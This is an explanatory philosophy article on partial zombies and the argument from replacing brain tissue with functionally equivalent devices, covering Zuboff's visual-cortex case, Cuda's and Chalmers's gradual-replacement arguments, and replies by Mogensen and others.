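# Partial zombies and the argument from replaced brain parts

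## What a partial zombie is

In the philosophy of mind, a partial zombie is an imagined person who has lost some conscious experience, such as part of their sight, but still believes, speaks and acts as if they had lost nothing. Many philosophers find the idea of such a person absurd. Some of them therefore argue that replacing brain tissue with an artificial part that did the same job would not reduce a person's experience, because if it did, the person would become a partial zombie.

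In *What Is a Mind?*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines a surgeon who secretly removes the left half of a man's visual cortex one night and replaces it with a device made of wires and transistors. The visual cortex is the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, and its left half handles the right side of the visual field (the right side of the scene, not the right eye). The device receives the same signals that the tissue received, and it sends the rest of the brain the same signals that the tissue would have sent. The next day the man reads a page from edge to edge, ducks when something flies at him from the right, and tells anyone who asks that both sides look the way they always have. He behaves this way because the parts of his brain that control speech, movement and thought receive exactly what they would have received from the missing tissue, so they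 do exactly what they would have done.

Zuboff holds that the right side of his visual field could not be blank while he goes on sincerely describing what is there. If it were blank, it would have no look for him at all, like the space behind his head. It would not be dark, because darkness is something a person can see. It is still natural to think that the right side could be blank, because the device contains no living tissue and experience may need living tissue.

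### The terms of the question

In this debate, "experience" means what it is like for someone to see, hear or feel. Philosophers also call it phenomenal consciousness, and its qualities, such as the look of red or the smell of roasting coffee, are called qualia. A zombie is an imagined being that functions just as a conscious person does but has no experience. A partial zombie lacks some experience but is otherwise conscious. If the man with the device has no visual experience on his right, he still sees the left side of the room, tastes his breakfast and feels the chair under him.

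A replacement part is an artificial device that sends the rest of the brain the same signals, in the same circumstances, as the tissue it replaces. A whole system does the same job as another if it has the same functional organization, which is usually defined as in David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). A system's functional organization is the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, its inputs and its outputs. Specifying it means stating how many components there are, how many states each can be in, how each component's state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on those previous states. The specification leaves out the material, so in principle a silicon system could have the organization that the brain has at the level of its neurons.

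Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same functional organization and are in corresponding states at the time. Chalmers adds the second condition because his sleeping twin might otherwise count as sharing his organization, though the twin does not share his experiences. Whether two systems are isomorphs also depends on how finely they are divided into parts. At a very coarse level, a brain has two parts, its hemispheres, and many other things also have two parts. Chalmers therefore requires a level fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of neurons probably suffices.

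Zuboff's case shows why the level matters. Zuboff specifies only the device's effects on the rest of the brain, so its insides could be anything. If half a visual cortex counts as a single component, the man today is a functional isomorph of the man he would have been without the operation. But if the components are neurons, he is one only if something inside the device stands in for each missing neuron, which Zuboff does not require.

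Functionalism is the view that a system's functional organization determines its mental states, including its experiences. On this view, the man sees normally on both sides, given that the device preserves the relevant organization. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that functionalism also entails that consciousness would persist even if every neuron were replaced, one after another. People who accept functionalism can still disagree about whether experience is anything over and above the physical process. Chalmers separates that question from the question of which physical properties give rise to experience, and his argument about replacement concerns only the latter.

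The biological view is that experience depends on living or neural material as well as on functional organization. Someone who holds this view can accept that the device supports the man's behaviour just as the tissue did, yet doubt that it contributes to his visual experience.

Before replacement cases became common, the two camps mostly traded examples. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China arranged to reproduce the organization of a single brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind, made a similar point with water pipes and wind machines. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to give rise to experience, yet they do. He calls the result a stand-off, which seems fair because both sides relied on intuitions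 they had no way to test. Replacement cases instead begin with a person whom everyone agrees is conscious, and change only part of his brain.

### Neighbouring cases

Two medical conditions, blindsight and Anton syndrome, can be confused with partial zombiehood because they resemble it. People with blindsight deny seeing anything in part or all of their visual field, yet guess well about what is there. Medical Xpress (2020) describes a man who insisted that he was only guessing what object was on a screen but was right over 90% of the time. People with Anton syndrome are blind from brain damage but deny being blind. The easiest way to distinguish the cases is to ask three separate questions about each.

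| | Behaves as if seeing | Believes he sees | Has visual experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blindsight (in the blind area) | In part, when asked to guess | No | None, by his own report |
| Anton syndrome | No | Yes | Probably none |
| Partial zombie (in the affected area) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full zombie | Yes | Yes, if belief is purely a matter of functioning | No, and no other experience either |

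"Behaves as if seeing" here means acting successfully on what is in view. On a looser reading, the entry for Anton patients would also be "yes", because *Perception Studies* reproduces a medical description in which they typically behave as if they were sighted. But they lack the information that sight would give them. The last column has "probably" because Chalmers says only that people who deny their blindness likely have no visual experience. The blindsight entry is also disputable, since some researchers think these patients have a faint or degraded kind of conscious vision.

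The partial zombie with the device is wrong about his experience, and his behavior never reveals the mistake. Both patients differ from him. The blindsight patient says he sees nothing and believes it, while the Anton patient's mistake shows as soon as he tries to find the door.

The term "partial zombie" has no settled meaning. In informal discussion, some people apply it to the blindsight patient, because he has some of the function of sight without its qualia, and they would call the man in Zuboff's case a total zombie with respect to vision. The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert uses the term differently in *Partial Zombies, Prostheses, and a Pretty Hard Problem*. His examples are a deaf person whose glasses turn speech and other sounds into a visual display that onlookers cannot detect, and a blind person whose sunglasses whisper a detailed description of the scene. Each can pass for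 someone with the missing sense but knows that he lacks it. Such people may show that behaviour is a poor guide to experience, but they have no false belief about what they experience. The argument from replaced brain parts requires the stricter sense, in which a partial zombie must believe he has the experience he lacks.

### Why a partial zombie is harder to accept than a full one

The full zombie and the partial zombie have nearly the same answers in the table. Most people who have thought about the matter find the partial zombie stranger, even though the full zombie lacks more conscious experience.

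A full zombie says "I love that smell" over a pan of coffee beans but smells nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether the zombie is mistaken, lying, or saying something neither true nor false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Zombies* reports Nigel Thomas's argument that every answer leads to serious problems. Chalmers writes that in a sense "there is nobody in there to be wrong", and whichever answer is right, no conscious subject suffers from the error.

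A partial zombie still has some conscious experience. The man with the device is awake, sane and attentive, and he has ordinary experience in half of his visual field. If he holds up two identical red cards, one on each side, and is asked whether they look alike, he says that they do. If the right half of his visual field is blank, the left card looks red to him and the right card looks like nothing. He has then missed the difference despite comparing the cards with full attention, and he will keep missing it however hard he tries.

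Zuboff adds that removing only some qualia makes the problem worse. Only a total absence of qualia could even seem to leave thought and behaviour unchanged, because no experience would remain to conflict with it. A missing right side of the man's visual experience conflicts with the left side, with his memory of how the right side of his bedroom looked yesterday, and with what he pictures when he shuts his eyes. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025), a more recent paper on physics and consciousness, reaches the same difficulty by a different argument. If a classical computer circuit cannot be conscious, then replacing a brain region with one might remove some qualia while the brain ran on as before. The paper argues that this seems contradictory, because people ordinarily know whether a decision came from something they consciously experienced or from a gut feeling.

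The man's own testimony can't settle the matter, because the device guarantees that he will say the cards look alike whether or not the right-hand card looks like anything to him. The blank half-field is hard to believe because we assume that people who are rational and paying attention are not hugely wrong about their own present experience. That assumption is plausible, and the case against partial zombies rests very largely on it. Anyone who defends the possibility of partial zombies has to explain why the assumption might fail in this one situation, or why it was never as secure as it looked.

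### Two kinds of possibility

The claim that partial zombies are impossible can mean either that they are logically impossible or that the laws of nature rule them out. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is naturally possible (also called nomologically or empirically possible) if it could happen under the actual laws of nature. A world in which Einstein's theory of relativity is false is logically possible, but as Chalmers observes, this doesn't refute Einstein.

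The best-known zombie debate is about whether zombies are logically or metaphysically possible, which some philosophers regard as the same thing. It bears on physicalism, the view that consciousness involves nothing beyond the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a zombie in this debate must be an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person, and the question is whether such a zombie is possible in any sense. Hardly anyone thinks that one could exist in our world. Even dualists, who hold that consciousness is something beyond the physical, can agree that the laws of nature rule it out.

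The man with the device differs physically from his former self, because transistors have replaced some of his neurons. A physicalist can therefore deny that zombies in the usual sense are possible and still suspect that this man's right side is blank. Many physicalists accept that a merely functional duplicate of a person might lack qualia. Chalmers, by contrast, finds it obvious that physical duplicates without experience are conceivable, but argues that in the actual world every functional isomorph of a conscious being is conscious.

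Zuboff and Chalmers, the main critics of partial zombies, make claims of different strength. Zuboff thinks the blank half-field is a contradiction that we can rule out by reasoning alone. Chalmers grants that a rational person who is massively wrong about his experience may well be logically possible, and argues only that such a person is very unlikely to exist in nature. Chalmers's claim is easier to defend, and it is the one that bears on what would happen to a real patient. Both hold that the argument would still work even if nobody could ever build the device.

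### Where the replacement cases came from

The thought experiment began as a reply to Searle, who argued in 1980 that a computer program could not by itself produce understanding, because understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain. In a commentary published alongside, *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, Zenon Pylyshyn (1980) imagined someone replacing the cells of a person's brain with chips that kept each cell's inputs and outputs the same. On Searle's view, he said, the person would go on talking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn's concern was meaning, and the focus on experience came later. Steven Savitt contributed *Searle's demon and the brain simulator*, which Chalmers dates to 1980 and Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations* to 1982. Tom Cuda (1985) directed his version at physicalists who, like Searle, are not functionalists.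 He imagined a large supply of tiny people who know a great deal of neurophysiology, each with a gadget for reading and changing the state of a neuron, and a man called Fred who agrees to a series of operations, the first of which removes a single neuron. By 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec was using electronic neurons to suggest that conscious experience would not change at all, in a version that *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) calls the brain prosthesis thought experiment. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle considered several outcomes, including one in which a patient knows that he is going blind while his voice, out of his control, reports a red object. That patient is not a partial zombie, because he is aware of his loss. Chalmers turned the gradual version into a systematic argument in 1995. Zuboff's version starts by replacing one large piece of the brain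 all at once, without a long series of steps, and asks what the person could possibly fail to notice.

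## Zuboff's case that a replaced part leaves experience unchanged

The man with the device tells everyone that his sight is normal on both sides, and Zuboff argues that he must be right. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The device affects the rest of the man's brain exactly as the missing tissue would have.
2. The man therefore speaks, acts and thinks exactly as he would have with the tissue in place.
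3. It is absurd to suppose that he speaks, acts and thinks in the same way while his experience is different.
4. So his experience is the same as it would have been with the tissue in place.

Premise 1 is true by stipulation, since the device would otherwise not be a replacement part.

Premise 2 nearly follows from premise 1, because the rest of the man's brain receives the same signals as before. This assumes that only those signals connect the visual cortex with what he says and does. Some dualists would deny that, because they hold that a non-physical mind receives information from the brain and acts back on it. Such a mind might respond to living tissue but not to transistors. Zuboff replies that his argument doesn't require a physical device to be able to preserve the man's mental functions. He claims only that anything that did preserve them, physical or not, would preserve his experience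 too.

The stipulation guarantees the same activity in the parts of the brain that do the thinking, but it guarantees the same thoughts only if that activity determines what the man believes. If his belief about how a red card looks to him partly consists of the look itself, a man without that look could not have quite the same belief, though he would use the same words. Chalmers allows for this in his own version of the argument by saying that his imagined patient makes false judgements "on a functional construal of judgment".

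The argument depends most on premise 3, the absurdity premise, because the description of the device does not entail it. Someone could accept everything the description says about wires and signals and still wonder whether the right side looks like anything to the man.

In *Thoughts About a Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*, a shorter paper from 2008, Zuboff defends the premise with a story. Doctors freeze him just after his death and revive him long afterwards. They tell him about a gadget that replaces his left visual cortex. He protests that it will leave him blind on the right or make things there look metallic, and that his vision is already perfect. The doctors explain that they have already installed it, because the accident that killed him had badly damaged the tissue. He thanks them and goes on with his life.

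Zuboff considers two ways to retell the story so that the man's experience changes. In "A Change Expressed", the man has complained since waking that the right side looks wrong. But if he complains, his speech centre must be receiving abnormal signals, so the doctors have not installed an equivalent device. In "A Change Unexpressed", the man says, does and thinks everything that a man with normal sight would, though the right side of his vision is a mess. Zuboff rejects this version too, because a man with such vision would bump into things on his right and plead with the doctors for help.

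Contrary to that last remark, the man would not bump into anything, whatever his experience was like, because the regions that control his movements receive normal signals. He would bump into the furniture only if the experience itself were steering him. A defender of the biological view will say that the signals steer him, and that living tissue supplies both the signals and the experience, while the device supplies only the signals. On that description, "A Change Unexpressed" is very strange but not obviously self-contradictory. Zuboff therefore has to show that experience could not be a separate product of the tissue, and most of his other arguments are meant to show this.

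### Why the man could not be pretending

The same behaviour can come from very different states of mind. An actor, for example, can scream without being in pain. This is a standard objection to behaviourism, the view that mental states are just dispositions to behave in certain ways. It might seem that the man with the device could likewise be hiding a blank half-field.

But to hide the blank, he would have to notice it, decide to conceal it, and keep track of what a sighted man would say. Zuboff points out that the parts of the brain that would do this lie outside the device and are in the same state as they would be in a man with nothing to hide. He also could not have learned to compensate less deliberately for a change in his vision, because learning would leave traces in the rest of his brain, which the stipulation rules out.

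This makes the argument stronger than an appeal to behaviour alone. The two men being compared have brains that match everywhere outside the replaced region, so any difference in their experience would have no effect on the rest of the brain.

### Partial and total changes

Philosophers have often imagined differences of this kind. In the best-known example, fire has looked to someone since birth the way a clear sky looks to other people, and the sky has looked to her the way fire looks to them. She learned to call fire "red" like everyone else, she thinks of red as a warm colour, and she stops at red lights. Nobody, including her, would ever discover the difference. Zuboff agrees that this seems easy to imagine, and so does an automaton with much the same pattern of mental functioning as a person but no experience at all.

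He thinks these cases seem harmless only because the change is total. A swap of red and blue could escape notice if it covered everything the woman sees, remembers and imagines, because every comparison she made would give the same result as before. If she had no experience at all, she would have none to compare.

The device replaces only half of a visual cortex. Suppose it swapped red and blue on the right side of the man's vision, and he kept his eyes on a lamp post while a red bus drove past from left to right. The bus would look red until it reached the lamp post and blue after that. He would remember it being red a second earlier, and if he then shut his eyes and pictured it, he would picture it red. Yet he would tell a friend that a red bus had just gone by and find nothing odd. If the right side were blank instead, the bus would disappear from his experience at the lamp post, and he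 would still say the same thing.

Zuboff sees no reason to expect the device to neatly swap red for blue, since nothing in its wires and transistors corresponds to such a swap. People who distrust the device expect it to give things a strange metallic look or no look at all, and neither would fit with what the man sees on the left.

He then argues from the partial case back to the total one. If red and blue could be totally swapped without changing any functioning, the two colour qualities would have to depend on things in the brain, which he calls chemical x and chemical y, that can change places without affecting how the brain functions. If the two chemicals could change places throughout the brain, they could also do so in the left visual cortex alone. A man with that partial swap would have red and blue reversed on one side only and never notice, which is absurd. So qualia do not depend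 on such chemicals, and the total swap is impossible too.

Zuboff uses this reasoning against the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who held that functional organization determines whether a state has qualia but not which qualia it has. On Zuboff's reading, Shoemaker rejected absent qualia because he considered only a partial absence, and accepted inverted qualia because he considered only a total inversion. Zuboff argues that if Shoemaker had considered the partial and total versions of each, he would have found that both seem possible when total and absurd when partial.

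The partial zombie is therefore essential to Zuboff's functionalism, because the absurdity is apparent only in partial cases. His argument from these cases back to the total case assumes that if something can vary throughout the brain, it can also vary in one region and change one part of experience. The chemicals could plausibly vary in one region, but it is less certain that this would change only one part of experience, since the effect of a local chemical change might depend on the condition of the whole brain.

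The argument also commits Zuboff to denying that colours could be totally swapped, though he finds such a swap easy to imagine. He argues that each colour has a unique set of relations to all the others. Green, for instance, looks right as a blend of blue and yellow. If green things had the look of red instead, the blend would look wrong, even to someone who had seen it that way from birth. No quality could have all of green's relations to the other colours without being green, just as no number could have nine's relation to three without being nine. On his view, a person who seems to imagine a harmless swap is really imagining a change in some subtle dispositions, such as how she would respond to blends and contrasts.

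Zuboff says that something like this account of colour must be true because the replacement argument requires it. He does not rely on the account being persuasive by itself. He also admits that the replacement argument and the inverted-colour argument have sometimes looked to him like an unresolvable paradox, and that he accepts functionalism as "by far the lesser of two apparent absurdities". This position is more modest than his claim elsewhere to have established functionalism by reasoning alone.

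Zuboff's argument for functionalism also requires that an unnoticed blank in the man's visual experience be a contradiction. If such a blank is only wildly implausible, we can still conclude that the man sees normally, but not that his experience consists in how his brain functions. A dualist could instead say that a law of nature ties experience to functional organization.

### What the visual cortex contributes

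Most people assume that the visual cortex first produces the look of a thing and that the rest of the brain then reacts to it. If that is right, a device could produce all the reactions without the look. Zuboff calls this view intrinsicism, because it makes the look depend on the visual processing's own properties, such as its chemistry. He separates the processing area, which includes the visual cortex, from the response area, which includes the parts of the brain responsible for speech, voluntary movement and thought. Intrinsicists place the look in the processing area, but Zuboff holds that it depends on how the processing prepares the response area to respond.

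Zuboff's main illustration is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to show the cube from above at one moment and from below at the next. The ink does not change when the cube flips, so the change must be in the viewer. A viewer who sees the lower square as the front is ready to point to it as the front, to imagine an object resting on top of the cube at a certain tilt, and to expect the cube to feel a certain way in her hands. When the cube flips, she becomes ready to do all of these things differently. Zuboff says that the new look consists in this new readiness, whereas most people would say that the look causes it. On his view, nobody could be ready in every way to treat the lower square as the front while seeing it as the back.

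The cube illustrates his view but gives it little independent support. Intrinsicists also expect the look and the readiness to change together, because they think one causes the other. Orientation is also a favourable example, since seeing a square as the front has a lot to do with knowing where to point and reach. Zuboff tries to extend the idea to colour with an experience of his own. A spot on his brown briefcase once looked pink until he realized that a narrow beam of sunlight was falling on it. The spot then looked like brightly lit brown, and he found he could switch between the two at will. He suggests that the switch was a change in how he was ready to respond to that colour next to others, in and out of the light.

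Zuboff has a cruder example that may be more convincing. He asks the reader to imagine feeling a pain in the right hand while being ready in every way to respond to it as a tickle on the sole of the left foot. It is hard to see what would make that a pain in the hand. This suggests that the broad character of a sensation depends on its role in the mind, though it is weaker evidence about fine differences, such as those between two shades of red.

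Zuboff still places seeing in the visual system, not in the response area. Some cells in the visual system fire only when a line lies at a certain angle. On his view, the firing of such a cell is the seeing of the angle, but only because of its effects on speech, thought and action. He compares the firing to a pawn in chess. The pawn is a piece of wood, not the whole game, but the wood is a pawn only because of its role in the game, and a piece of stone could play that role equally well. This is a version of the causal role identity thesis, which identifies a mental state with whatever plays a certain causal role in the mind. Zuboff insists that the role also determines what the state feels like.

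In Zuboff's theory, a part of the brain contributes to experience by affecting the mental functions in a certain way. A device that has the same effects on them as the left visual cortex therefore makes the same contribution. The device's activity is the man's seeing, just as the tissue's activity was, and not a cover for a missing experience. The theory also implies that if a surgeon cut the connections between a healthy visual cortex and the mental functions one after another, the patient would gradually stop seeing, even if the cortex went on processing signals from the eyes normally.

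The comparison with the pawn illustrates the view but doesn't prove it. Whether a piece is a pawn depends only on the rules of chess, not on its material. But a pawn can burn only if it is made of a material such as wood, and defenders of the biological view think that having experience may be more like being able to burn.

### Why he thinks the material could not matter

Zuboff has another objection to intrinsicism, which concerns how people talk about their experience. Suppose the look of red consisted in the presence of chemical x in the visual cortex. The chemical stays there, and only signals travel to the speech centre. If the same signals came from chemical y or from a transistor, the person would say the same things about red. Zuboff concludes that the chemical's own nature would have no more influence on speech than an epiphenomenon, a by-product of brain activity that has no effects.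 He finds this hard to accept, since the look of red is surely part of why philosophers talk about it. He adds that a neuron that responds to right angles probably differs very little inside from one that responds to red, and that the obvious difference is in their connections.

The objection shows that a person's reports could not reveal whether chemical x was present, but it does not quite show that the chemical has no influence. A steel spring closes a door partly because of the properties of steel, even though a rubber band could have closed it too. Similarly, a physicalist could say that the experience of red is a chemical process that causes ordinary people to talk about red, and that something else causes the man with the device to use the same words. She would have to accept that his reports would be the same whether or not he had the experience. The dispute over the absurdity premise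 is largely about whether this could be true of a sincere, attentive person's reports.

Zuboff also argues from evolution. Natural selection shaped the visual cortex through the cortex's effects on behaviour, so it could not favour one chemical over another if both had the same effects. If the look of red depended on chemical x, that chemical would have to be in the right places throughout vision, memory and imagination for a remembered tomato to match one on the table. Selection would not ensure this, because an animal with mismatched qualia would survive equally well. Zuboff concludes that if qualia depended on such details, they would almost certainly be mismatched, and they clearly are not.

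Order can arise without selection for it, which weakens the evolutionary argument. The brain uses similar cells and chemistry in many regions, so a chemical might accompany red throughout the brain simply because the brain handles red in similar ways everywhere. The argument also relies on the same trust in introspection as the absurdity premise. We think our qualia are orderly because they seem orderly to us, but if Zuboff's opponents are right, we would make the same judgement even if our qualia were disorderly.

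### A patient who moves by sight and denies seeing

Zuboff raises a medical case, from the neurologist Norman Geschwind, that appears to count against him. Damage between the patient's visual cortex and speech centre has left the visual cortex working, but the speech centre receives nothing from it. When asked what he sees, the patient says either that he is blind or that he sees something very different from what is there. Yet he walks around and handles objects by sight, because his visual cortex is still connected to the regions that control movement. Zuboff calls the condition a form of aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage.

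Before hearing of such patients, most people would have said that nobody could honestly deny seeing a scene while finding his way through it. Since such patients exist, a critic can ask why the absurdity of a partial zombie should count as evidence against it.

Zuboff answers that the patient is in two visual states at once, one that guides his movements and another that informs his speech. Both belong to him, but in each it seems to him that it is the only one, so he can be in both without knowing it. His movements and speech therefore don't agree with each other, but each still agrees with the experience it rests on. By contrast, if the right side were blank for the man with the device, his statement that the bus looks red would not agree with the experience it rests on, and Zuboff regards this as a contradiction.

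The reply succeeds in one respect, because it shows that Geschwind's patient is not a real-life partial zombie and that his existence does not prove there could be one. His condition shows in his behavior, since he will reach accurately for a cup that he says he cannot see, whereas the behavior of the man with the device would never reveal any difference.

The case still weakens Zuboff's position. On his own account, a conscious person has visual experience but sincerely denies having it, which is a large mistake about one's present experience. Zuboff accepts that this seems impossible but is not, so he needs a further reason to think that the case of the device is impossible. His reason is that a function can't occur without the experience it rests on. Taken literally, that is true but trivial, since a report that rests on an experience requires the experience. His opponents think the man's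 report rests on signals from the device, not on an experience of the right side. If Zuboff insists that every sincere report of an experience must rest on a matching experience, he is asserting the absurdity premise again.

A further difficulty arises when the patient describes something that isn't there. Zuboff has to say that the patient has a visual experience that fits the description, even though the patient's speech centre receives nothing from his visual cortex. It seems simpler to say that the patient produces the description without having such an experience, but Zuboff can't accept this because he holds that no one can sincerely report seeing something without having the experience they describe.

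Zuboff could perhaps retreat to the more cautious claim that testimony guarantees an experience only when it agrees completely with how the person acts, what he remembers and what is actually there. Everything that the man with the device says about his right side meets this condition, whereas the patient's description conflicts with the way he moves. The claim would fit Zuboff's account of the Necker cube, in which the look depends on the whole pattern of readiness and not on speech alone. It would also mean that sincere testimony by itself guarantees very little.

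### Cuda's argument against Searle

The closest forerunner Zuboff knows of is a 1973 discussion by his teacher Gilbert Harman of what would happen if a person's pain centre were replaced. Cuda's argument, part of the later exchange with Searle, has a narrower purpose than Zuboff's. It leaves dualism aside and is aimed at people who reject functionalism because it implies that the wrong things are conscious, such as a brain simulator built from water pipes.

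His tiny people turn an ordinary man into something very like that simulator. After the surgeon removes the first neuron from Fred's brain, one of the tiny people can do its job by using his gadget to read the neurons that used to send it signals and set the states of the neurons that used to receive signals from it. If the surgeon does the same with every other neuron, Fred's skull will eventually contain tiny people instead of neurons. Together they have the functional organization of Fred's brain, and Fred talks and behaves just as he did before the surgery.

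Searle would agree that Fred is conscious at the start. If he thinks that the crowd cannot produce consciousness in Fred, he has to say that Fred loses it somewhere along the way. If a single operation removes all of it, then one neuron made the difference between full consciousness and none. Otherwise Fred loses it gradually, and for part of the series he lacks some of his experience while sincerely saying that nothing has changed. The argument works only if this kind of partial loss is impossible, or at least very hard to believe. If it isn't, Searle can say that Fred's consciousness faded without anyone noticing, including Fred.

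Cuda's argument therefore depends on the same premise as Zuboff's. If the surgeon started with the left visual cortex, at some point the tiny people would have taken over only that region. Fred would then be in the same position as the man with the device, and we would again have to ask whether the right side of his visual field could be blank.

Cuda's method has an advantage over Zuboff's because it preserves the contribution of every neuron, so it also answers people who suspect that a single device with unknown contents would leave out something important. Zuboff himself switches to replacing neurons one at a time when he extends his argument from the visual cortex to the regions responsible for speech, movement and thought. A large device in those regions might produce the right effects without carrying out the mental function that normally produces them, and he thinks this method avoids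 that danger.

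## Chalmers's case from gradual replacement, and Searle's rival account

Chalmers uses a series of replacements like Cuda's to support a general law, which he calls the principle of organizational invariance. According to this principle, if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain has experiences of exactly the same kind.

The principle doesn't imply that anyone could build such a system out of silicon. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the principle could be true even if only living cells could have a brain's functional organization. Chalmers agrees that if silicon cannot do what a neuron does, the question of what a silicon isomorph would experience does not arise.

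The principle would be false if a functional isomorph of a conscious person had no experience (absent qualia) or had a different kind of experience, such as blue where the person has red (inverted qualia). Chalmers uses the fading qualia argument against absent qualia, and the dancing qualia argument against both absent and inverted qualia.

### The dilemma

Chalmers begins by imagining himself at a basketball game. The fans are shouting, the players wear bright red and yellow, he can smell junk food, and his head is throbbing. He then imagines a silicon copy of himself, called Robot, at the same game, and supposes that Robot would have no experience at all, an idea he aims to refute.

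Between Chalmers and Robot there is a long series of possible systems. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny transducers turn the electrical signals and chemical ions that reach it into a digital signal, the chip computes a result, and other components turn that result into the right electrical and chemical outputs. In the second system, a chip also replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. As the silicon region grows, it uses biochemistry only where it meets living tissue, and the last system uses none. If the brain's other cells, such as glia, turn out to matter, chips replace them too.

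Every system in the series has Chalmers's functional organization, so they all behave exactly as he would. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If Robot has no experience, then somewhere along the series experience either fades by degrees or vanishes at one step.
2. It is very unlikely that experience would vanish at one step.
3. It is very unlikely that experience would fade by degrees while the person's functioning stayed the same.
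4. So it is very unlikely that Robot has no experience.

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, reduces the argument to two premises: (1) if absent qualia are possible, so are fading qualia, and (2) fading qualia are not possible. The first premise relies on the argument that experience would not disappear suddenly, which needs its own defence. Chalmers denies that either version of the argument is a form of the paradox of the heap, because he allows that experience could come in degrees and objects to the intermediate cases on other grounds.

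### Could experience vanish at one step?

If experience vanished at one step, a single neuron would make the difference between vividly experiencing a basketball game and experiencing nothing. A surgeon could turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron with its chip. If the surgeon replaced the neuron a little at a time, replacing a few molecules would have the same effect. Chalmers argues that this would require a sudden jump in the laws of nature, whereas in every fundamental law we know of, one quantity depends continuously on another. He also thinks that any particular point for the loss, such as when half or a quarter of the neurons remain, would be arbitrary.

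Ordinary objects do seem to change suddenly after a long series of small changes. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, imagines someone cutting through a rope one molecule at a time while a vase hangs from it. At some point the rope fails and the vase smashes. He also mentions the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is above a threshold, even though frequency varies continuously.

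Chalmers replies to such examples that a small cause can have a large effect while the quantities involved still pass through all the values in between. The falling vase passes through every height on its way to the floor. The reply fits the electron less well, since it either leaves the metal or stays in it, though the probability that it leaves can still vary smoothly.

A mathematical model by Sebastián and Martínez, which Mogensen discusses, shows what a sudden loss might involve. In the model, H is how vivid a person's experience is, L corresponds to the number of active neurons, and vividness changes over time according to this equation:

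dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Vividness stops changing when the right-hand side equals zero. If L is between −1/4 and 0 (the scale for L is arbitrary, so it can be negative), vividness can settle either at zero or at a positive value whose square is (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2. The positive value is 1 when L is 0 and about 0.71 when L is −1/4. If L falls below −1/4, the positive value no longer exists and vividness drops to zero, so losing one more neuron could end a fairly vivid experience.

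Mogensen objects that there is no reason to think vividness follows such an equation, and that even in the model it declines continuously to zero over time. The model also still has the problem that sudden loss was supposed to avoid, because vividness falls by nearly 30% between L = 0 and the collapse, and the person would not notice this if his functional organization stayed the same throughout.

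Mogensen weakens one of Chalmers's points. Some researchers think normal experience may consist of separate frames with gaps between them. If so, we don't notice the gaps because we aren't conscious during them, and a person whose whole experience switched on and off might not notice either. The idea of a surgeon turning experience on and off is therefore less bizarre than it sounds, provided all of it goes off at once.

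If experience disappeared suddenly and completely, nobody in the series would be a partial zombie. As Aides notes, Chalmers finds it reasonable that a system with no experience could be wrong about having it, so he has no comparable objection to the systems after the loss. Someone who holds the biological view could say the loss happens this way, but she would have to accept that one neuron, or part of one, makes the difference between full experience and none. That is hard to believe, though Chalmers's appeal to known physical laws doesn't quite rule it out. Aides also asks why those laws should be a guide here, since Chalmers himself thinks nobody could have predicted experience from physics alone.

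### Joe at the basketball game

If experience fades instead, some system near the middle of the series has much less of it than Chalmers but still has some. Chalmers calls this system Joe. Joe shouts about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only faint pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise, though he hears only a distant rumble. He says his head is throbbing when he feels at most a twinge.

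Joe's experience has lost distinctions as well as strength. He can sort a pile of red shirts by shade as accurately as Chalmers can, because his brain still responds differently to slightly different wavelengths. He says that each shirt looks a little different from the next, though many look the same to him. Chalmers argues that any gradual fading must involve losses like these. If experience stayed bright and detailed until the end and then disappeared, the loss would be sudden.

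Joe is therefore wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, and he has no way of finding out. Experience also fades when someone falls asleep, but a drowsy person does not believe that she is wide awake. Dogs presumably have a poorer experience of colour than people do, but they are also worse at telling colours apart. In both cases, poorer experience comes with poorer functioning, whereas Joe functions as well as he ever did. Chalmers also distinguishes Joe from patients who deny that they are blind, because their reasoning is impaired and his is not. Critics reply that Joe's introspection must be impaired.

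It is hard to say exactly how bad Joe's mistake is. If his whole experience has faded evenly, including the colours he remembers and the sounds he imagines, he has nothing brighter to compare it with. An even fading, like Zuboff's total swap of red and blue, may seem easier to accept than it should.

### Replacing vision first

Chalmers says that the chips replace neighbouring neurons, but he doesn't specify where in the brain they go first. Mogensen considers a surgeon who replaces all the neurons that encode visual information before touching any others. On a simple version of the biological view, Joe would then have no visual experience, but he would still hear the crowd, smell the food and feel his headache just as Chalmers does. He would also describe the uniforms in detail and insist that he sees them clearly.

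This Joe is a partial zombie in the strict sense, and the example avoids the question of what it would mean for all of someone's experience to become fainter.

The order of replacement also makes sudden loss less useful to the critic. Suppose that Joe's vision vanishes all at once when the surgeon replaces a certain neuron in his visual cortex. If his hearing remains, he is now a partial zombie. To avoid this, the critic must say either that Joe loses his hearing at the same moment, though the surgeon hasn't touched the neurons that process sound, or that he keeps his vision as long as he keeps everything else. Mogensen defends a view of the second kind, on which the parts of an experience cannot disappear separately. Without some such view, anyone who denies that Robot has experience must accept a partial zombie at some point in the series.

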